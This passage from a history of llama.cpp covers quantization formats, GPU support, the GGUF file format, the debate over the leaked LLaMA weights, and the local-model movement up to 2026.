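The method helped most below 4 bits. At 3 bits, the 13B model took 6.45 GB and had a perplexity of 5.51, still better than the 7B model at 16 bits. At 2 bits, the 13B model took 4.95 GB and had a perplexity of 6.74, making it both larger and worse than the 7B model in Q4_0.

The June formats used several layouts. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* describes Q4_K, for example, as having super-blocks of 256 weights with 6-bit scales and minimums, and using 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0. The finished files mix formats to give more bits to the matrices most affected by rounding, so "2-bit" was a loose description. llama.cpp's *quantize* (2023) lists the Q2_K mix at 3.35 bits per weight for a 7B model.

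Results for OpenLLaMA 7B, an independent reproduction of Meta's model, show what the new formats gained:

| Format | Perplexity | Increase over 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.9966 | – |
| Q6_K | 7.0050 | 0.1% |
| Q5_K | 7.0272 | 0.4% |
| Q4_K | 7.1116 | 1.6% |
| Q4_0 | 7.2116 | 3.1% |
| Q3_K | 7.3837 | 5.5% |
| Q2_K | 8.5152 | 21.7% |

Reading a few answers was a poor substitute for such tests. While writing the 2-bit code for Nvidia cards, Kawrakow tried some prompts on the 7B model and found the replies perfectly reasonable. The larger models then produced nonsense, which exposed a bug in the code, according to the notes to llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*.

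Later measurements have mostly upheld the 4-bit results but not the 3-bit ones. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, ikawrakow reports much higher quantization errors for Meta's 2024 LLaMA-3 models than for any earlier ones. *qwen3 4b lowram bench*, a 2026 test of a small Chinese model, found almost no loss at 6 bits and a 2.2% rise in perplexity with Q4_K_M, the usual 4-bit mix. With the 3-bit mix, perplexity rose 16.6%, or 10.4% when the quantizer used sample text to identify the most important weights. Developers now train small models on far more text, which probably makes them more sensitive to rounding, and a model with 4 billion weights is already more sensitive than one with 7 billion.

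Perplexity is also an average over ordinary prose, so a small rise can hide a larger loss on a particular task. The 2026 *GGUF quantization guide* advises users to test a quantized model on their own work.

### Support for graphics processors

By the end of May, contributors had written much of the GPU code that Gerganov had avoided in March. At first the program used the GPU only to read the prompt, where it can process many tokens at once and so has a lot of arithmetic to offload. Later code kept layers of the model in the GPU's memory and used the GPU to generate text too.

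Gerganov wrote the version for Apple's GPUs himself, using the Metal framework, and released it on 4 June. While working on the multiplication routine, he noted "wrong results", then "still wrong" and "still does not work", before getting it to work. With Kawrakow's 2-bit format, a 7B model took about 36 milliseconds per token on the CPU of an M2 Max laptop. A later llama.cpp change lists about 24 milliseconds with Metal, apparently on similar hardware.

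On 13 June a post about "full CUDA GPU acceleration" brought Nvidia's cards to the front page of Hacker News. Kawrakow's measurements from that month, again with the 2-bit format, used an RTX 4080, an expensive gaming card with 16 GB of memory:

| Model | ms per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 15.5 | 65 |
| 13B | 25.4 | 39 |
| 30B | 55.8 | 18 |
| 65B, 32 layers on the GPU | 330 | 3 |
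| 65B, CPU only | 470 | 2 |

The 65B model did not fit on the card, so the CPU still had to process 48 of its 80 layers. At the CPU's usual speed, those layers alone take about 280 milliseconds. The card processed the other 32 in almost no time, but this did not speed up the CPU's share. Even so, splitting a model this way was new to many users, who could now get some benefit from their graphics card when running a model too big to fit on it.

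The limited gains on laptops have a related cause. In August 2023, Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of an M2 MacBook with Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip with about 200 times the computing power but only about 20 times the memory bandwidth. Since bandwidth usually limits speed for a single user, the laptop should be only about 20 times slower. This is also why a CPU program had been worth using.

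After llama.cpp added GPU support, a commenter on Hacker News observed that it had begun as a CPU-only program and now seemed to be adding support for every computing device possible. Many in the thread liked it because they could compile it with one command and avoid the complicated set of Python packages that AI software usually needs. Nvidia support brought back some of that complexity, and one user had just lost an hour because the build had picked up the wrong copy of Nvidia's compiler.

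### ggml.ai

In early June Gerganov announced a company, ggml.ai, to support ggml's development. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross provided pre-seed funding, the money a start-up raises before it has much of a business. Three months earlier Gerganov had hoped to spend less time on these projects. On his GitHub page *Become a sponsor to Georgi Gerganov*, he wrote that he had not expected the interest at all. He asked donors to sponsor the other contributors instead, and said he would most likely spend any money sent to him on new Apple hardware.

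The company's website, *AI at the edge*, sets out three principles. The code should stay as small and simple as possible, development should stay open to everyone, and contributors should have fun and try "crazy ideas". ggml and the related projects remained free under the MIT license. The company describes the arrangement as "open core" and reserves the right to develop extensions under a commercial license.

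Some programmers doubted that this was a business. One on Hacker News warned that large competitors could make such code obsolete without notice. Another replied that ggml was a general library and that adding a new model to it was usually not hard.

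## The local open-weight movement after llama.cpp, 2023 to 2026

The day after Gerganov released llama.cpp, Simon Willison compared the moment to August 2022, when Stable Diffusion let people generate images on their own computers, and credited the combination of LLaMA and llama.cpp (*Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, 2023). Three years later he went further, writing that Gerganov's work had "kicked off the local model movement" (*ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, 2026). Most of the software people now use to run models at home depends on llama.cpp, but it is harder to say whether the program started the movement, because several other things happened in the same few months.

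### Programs built on llama.cpp

Early users wanted a model they could chat with, but raw LLaMA only continued text. On 13 March 2023 Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the 7B model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, they withheld the weights while they talked to Meta. Other programmers repeated the training, and within days one of them published alpaca.cpp, a modified llama.cpp with a chat interface. At the end of the month the company Nomic AI released GPT4All, another fine-tuned LLaMA, with a chat program also derived from llama.cpp.

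Gerganov was experimenting too, and by 27 March he had connected LLaMA, his Whisper program and the Mac's built-in speech command into an assistant he could talk to offline. By 31 March, ggml could run Cerebras-GPT, a model whose license, unlike LLaMA's, allowed commercial use. Willison records both in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”*, a running log of Gerganov's work.

Later programs let users run models without compiling anything. Ollama, released in July 2023, downloads a model and starts it with one command. LM Studio does the same from a desktop window. llamafile, which Justine Tunney developed with Mozilla, packs llama.cpp and a model's weights into a single file that runs on several operating systems. People who use these programs may never have heard of llama.cpp, so its GitHub page is a poor guide to how many people rely on it.

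### GGUF

These programs needed model files that would keep working, but llama.cpp's format changes that spring had repeatedly broken old ones, partly because the old files stored a model's settings as an unlabeled list of numbers in a fixed order. A program had to know in advance what each number meant, and adding a setting broke compatibility.

In August the project introduced GGUF, which gives every setting a name. A file has these parts, in order:

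1. The four letters "GGUF", a version number, and counts of the matrices and settings that follow.
2. The settings, as pairs of names and values. One pair might give the architecture as "llama", another the context length (how many tokens the model can handle at once) as 4,096. The tokenizer's vocabulary is here too.
3. An entry for each matrix, with its name, dimensions, number format and position in the file.
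4. The weights.

A program reading a GGUF file looks up the settings it needs and can ignore the rest, so developers can add new settings without breaking old files. Each matrix has its own number format, so one file can mix 4-bit and 6-bit weights, as the k-quants do. The file also records each matrix's position, which lets a program find it when the file is memory-mapped. GGUF also made it easier to support models that weren't based on LLaMA. llama.cpp now runs Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and many others, and a user usually needs only one download for each.

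### How much credit llama.cpp deserves

In his 2023 article, Willison wrote that dozens of earlier open models had not satisfied him because he wanted one that was easy to run on his own hardware, roughly as capable as GPT-3, and open enough to modify. llama.cpp made LLaMA easy to run, Meta had made it capable, and the person who leaked the weights had made it open enough to modify.

Earlier open-weight models show how much LLaMA mattered. EleutherAI had released GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, in 2022. Gerganov had GPT-J running on his MacBook before LLaMA came out, but no movement followed. Quantized to 4.5 bits per weight, GPT-NeoX would have taken about 11 GB, so it could have fit on a laptop too, but it was a weaker model than LLaMA. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the LLaMA paper reports 33.6% for GPT-NeoX and 46.9% for LLaMA-13B.

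Shawn Presser, who had helped to start EleutherAI, explained why volunteers had not done better. In an interview transcript he posted as shawwn, he recalled that they took several months just to organize the training data. He also told The Verge that the largest public language model before LLaMA had 20 billion weights, overlooking BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion. BLOOM was impractical to run at home, however, because it would have needed about 100 GB of memory even at 4.5 bits per weight.

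VentureBeat credited the leak of the LLaMA weights, rather than Meta's release to researchers, with first giving developers around the world full access to a model of GPT quality. Without the leak, llama.cpp would have served only people whose applications Meta had approved, at least until somebody released a comparable model.

Some people were already running LLaMA at home before llama.cpp, on gaming cards and in one case on a desktop CPU. In March 2023, the same month llama.cpp appeared, a project called GPTQ-for-LLaMa brought 4-bit weights to Nvidia cards, so owners of gaming PCs would have had their own local models within weeks even without llama.cpp. llama.cpp was much easier to install, and it let people run models on MacBooks and soon on ordinary PCs without a suitable graphics card. It made a movement that had already begun larger and probably faster.

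Meta then made it legal for nearly everyone to build products on one of its models. In March, Willison had expected LLaMA to end up as a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms, and most big AI companies were still offering the public only chatbots and portals, as Guzman (2023) noted in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 free for "research and commercial use", according to Confino (2023) in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*. The license was stricter than the headline's "open source" normally implies. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. Ollama also appeared that July.

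Willison's 2023 account, with its two causes, therefore fits the evidence better than his 2026 one, but it still leaves out the leak and Llama 2's license.

### The dispute over uncontrolled copies

On 8 March 2023, two days before llama.cpp came out, The Verge wrote that downloading LLaMA would do very little for the average internet user. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, called LLaMA's computing demands the "number one constraint" on using it. llama.cpp removed much of that constraint within the week, which made the debate about the leak more urgent.

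Critics of the weights' spread worried most that nobody could undo it. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Meta could not monitor private copies for such abuse or retrain them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that nobody fully knew what these models could do. CyberScoop reported that he saw each widely distributed model as another chance for someone to find a dangerous capability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution considered Meta's half-open release the worst outcome, because the public still had little access while every malicious actor could get a copy.

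Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made the fullest version of this case in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak, and asked what risk assessment it had done, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered giving them access through its own servers instead. They also acknowledged that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that keeping AI inside a few companies could stifle competition.

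Presser thought the gains would outweigh the harms "by at least 10 to 1", and possibly by 100 or 1,000 to 1. He could imagine a model phoning old people all day to trick them out of their bank details. But he argued that doing harm with a language model takes talent, dedication and time, which criminals tend to lack, while almost anyone could benefit from a patient personal tutor or an assistant that reads their email. Matthew Di Ferrante, the engineer who had verified the leaked files, saw open models as protection against a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others.

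Two Princeton researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), made the most careful argument on this side in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They pointed out that GPT-J and similar models had been public for years without a documented case of malicious use outside research. They thought that writing lies was already easy, and that the hard part was spreading them or finding people who would fall for a scam. A colleague, Matt Salganik, asked whether malicious users might just be better at hiding. One of the two replied that software for detecting AI text was unreliable on single messages but worked much better across many. They also wrote that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared over the next few months, and that it would count against open models if criminals began using AI-written malware in real attacks.

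In early May a Google engineer's internal memo leaked under the title "We Have No Moat", a moat being a lasting advantage over competitors. The engineer warned that hobbyists working with LLaMA were solving problems Google still considered open. *Open-Source LLMs*, an essay Schneier wrote with Jim Waldo that June, summarized the memo as giving the open-source community an overwhelming lead, although the engineer had rated Google's models slightly higher in quality. Schneier and Waldo concluded that regulators could no longer control research, because so many people in so many countries were modifying models on laptops, and would have to regulate use or offer incentives instead. One reader, Volker Schwaberow, objected that training a large model still took resources that only a few companies and institutions had.

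### What happened to the forecasts

Presser predicted that within two years at most, people would have something like ChatGPT on their laptops. Scores collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggest he was right. In June 2024 Google released Gemma 2 27B. Its weights take up about 15 GB at 4 bits. On LM Arena, where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers, it has a rating of 1,286, compared with 1,275 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a stronger model than the ChatGPT he had in mind. It also scored slightly higher than that GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 36% to 31%, though guessing gets 25%. A laptop with 32 GB of memory could run Gemma, but the 8 GB machines common in 2023 could not.

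The Google engineer was half right, since open models have stayed close behind the best closed ones but have not overtaken them. From January to May 2026, the most capable open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities. Schwaberow's objection has also held up well, as the models people run at home come mostly from companies such as Alibaba, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Hobbyists quantize, modify and package these models but seldom train a competitive one from scratch.

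The evidence on misuse is less clear. Three months after the leak, the senators' examples of harm from LLaMA were the Alpaca chatbot, which Stanford had withdrawn because it gave false and troubling answers, and automated profiles and conversations on Tinder. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions a chatbot on the chat service Discord that users had prompted to produce hate speech. None of this was the wave that Ladish expected, so by Kapoor and Narayanan's test, those first months supported their view. But the test is weak for local models, because a scammer who uses one leaves no record on a company's servers.

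Kapoor and Narayanan had also said that AI-written malware in real attacks would count against open models. An experiment from October 2026 shows how much such models can now help an attacker, though it was not a real attack. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the hole. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned fixes of this kind into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On cyber tasks in general, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models. Models this capable usually need far more memory than a home computer has, so the danger Clark described currently comes more from downloadable weights than from local inference.

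### How far home computers trail

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for the best available performance to reach a single gaming card. Its researchers first worked out how large a model would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500:

memory needed = weights + stored attention results + overhead

They allowed 0.54 bytes of memory per weight, typical of 4-bit formats, plus 6.6 GB for the attention results of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for overhead. This gave a limit of about 40 billion weights, or 28 billion for the older RTX 4090. They then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best models within the limit and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the two lines.

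| Test | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences | 12.4 |

The first three results are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the longer lag on LM Arena may be closer to what users experience. The memory calculation also overstates how large a current model can fit on the card, because these models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. With 20,000 tokens, the attention results take about 15 GB, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion weights.

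Apple's laptops can run larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB, the most memory Apple offered throughout the period. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but the index's points have no fixed size, so a doubled score doesn't show that intelligence doubled. The hardware limit barely changed over those two years, so nearly all the improvement came from better models and better compression. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47, ran from a GGUF file with many of its weights in 2-bit form.

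### The project in 2026

On 20 February 2026, ggml.ai joined Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open-weight models. In *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), Hugging Face promised long-term funding and said that Gerganov's team would keep working full time on llama.cpp and make its own technical decisions. Two of the project's main contributors already worked at Hugging Face.

Most developers publish the code for a new model in transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. Somebody then has to reimplement the design in llama.cpp before people can run the model there. The two teams want to reduce this to almost a single click. They also plan to make the software easier for casual users, a job that llama.cpp's developers had mostly left to Ollama and LM Studio.

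Willison was optimistic because Hugging Face had looked after transformers well, but some users who commented on the announcement were not. One listed open-source projects that they thought had gone downhill after a company took them over, and another expected Hugging Face to require a login one day. The MIT license limits any owner's control because anyone may copy the existing code and develop it further, though a copy would still need maintainers. By May the project had more than 109,000 stars on GitHub, and version 1.1.0 came out on 26 November.

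In March 2026 Gerganov explained why people found local models disappointing as coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. He mostly blamed the harness, the program that passes the model its instructions and carries out its actions, and the chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends. Different groups develop these parts, and he thought that whatever a user was seeing was very probably "still broken in some subtle way". Such faults are easy to miss because a model with a slightly wrong prompt still writes fluent text.

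By June he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half, on a Mac with an M2 Ultra chip or a PC with an RTX 5090. He called it very capable for coding, but gave it small maintenance jobs on his own projects, "nothing really impressive". He had also removed most of the parts he had complained about in March. His harness was an agent called pi, which he ran offline with a short prompt and nearly everything stripped out. He wrote that he would use the model much more if he didn't have to spend so much time reviewing other people's changes to the code.
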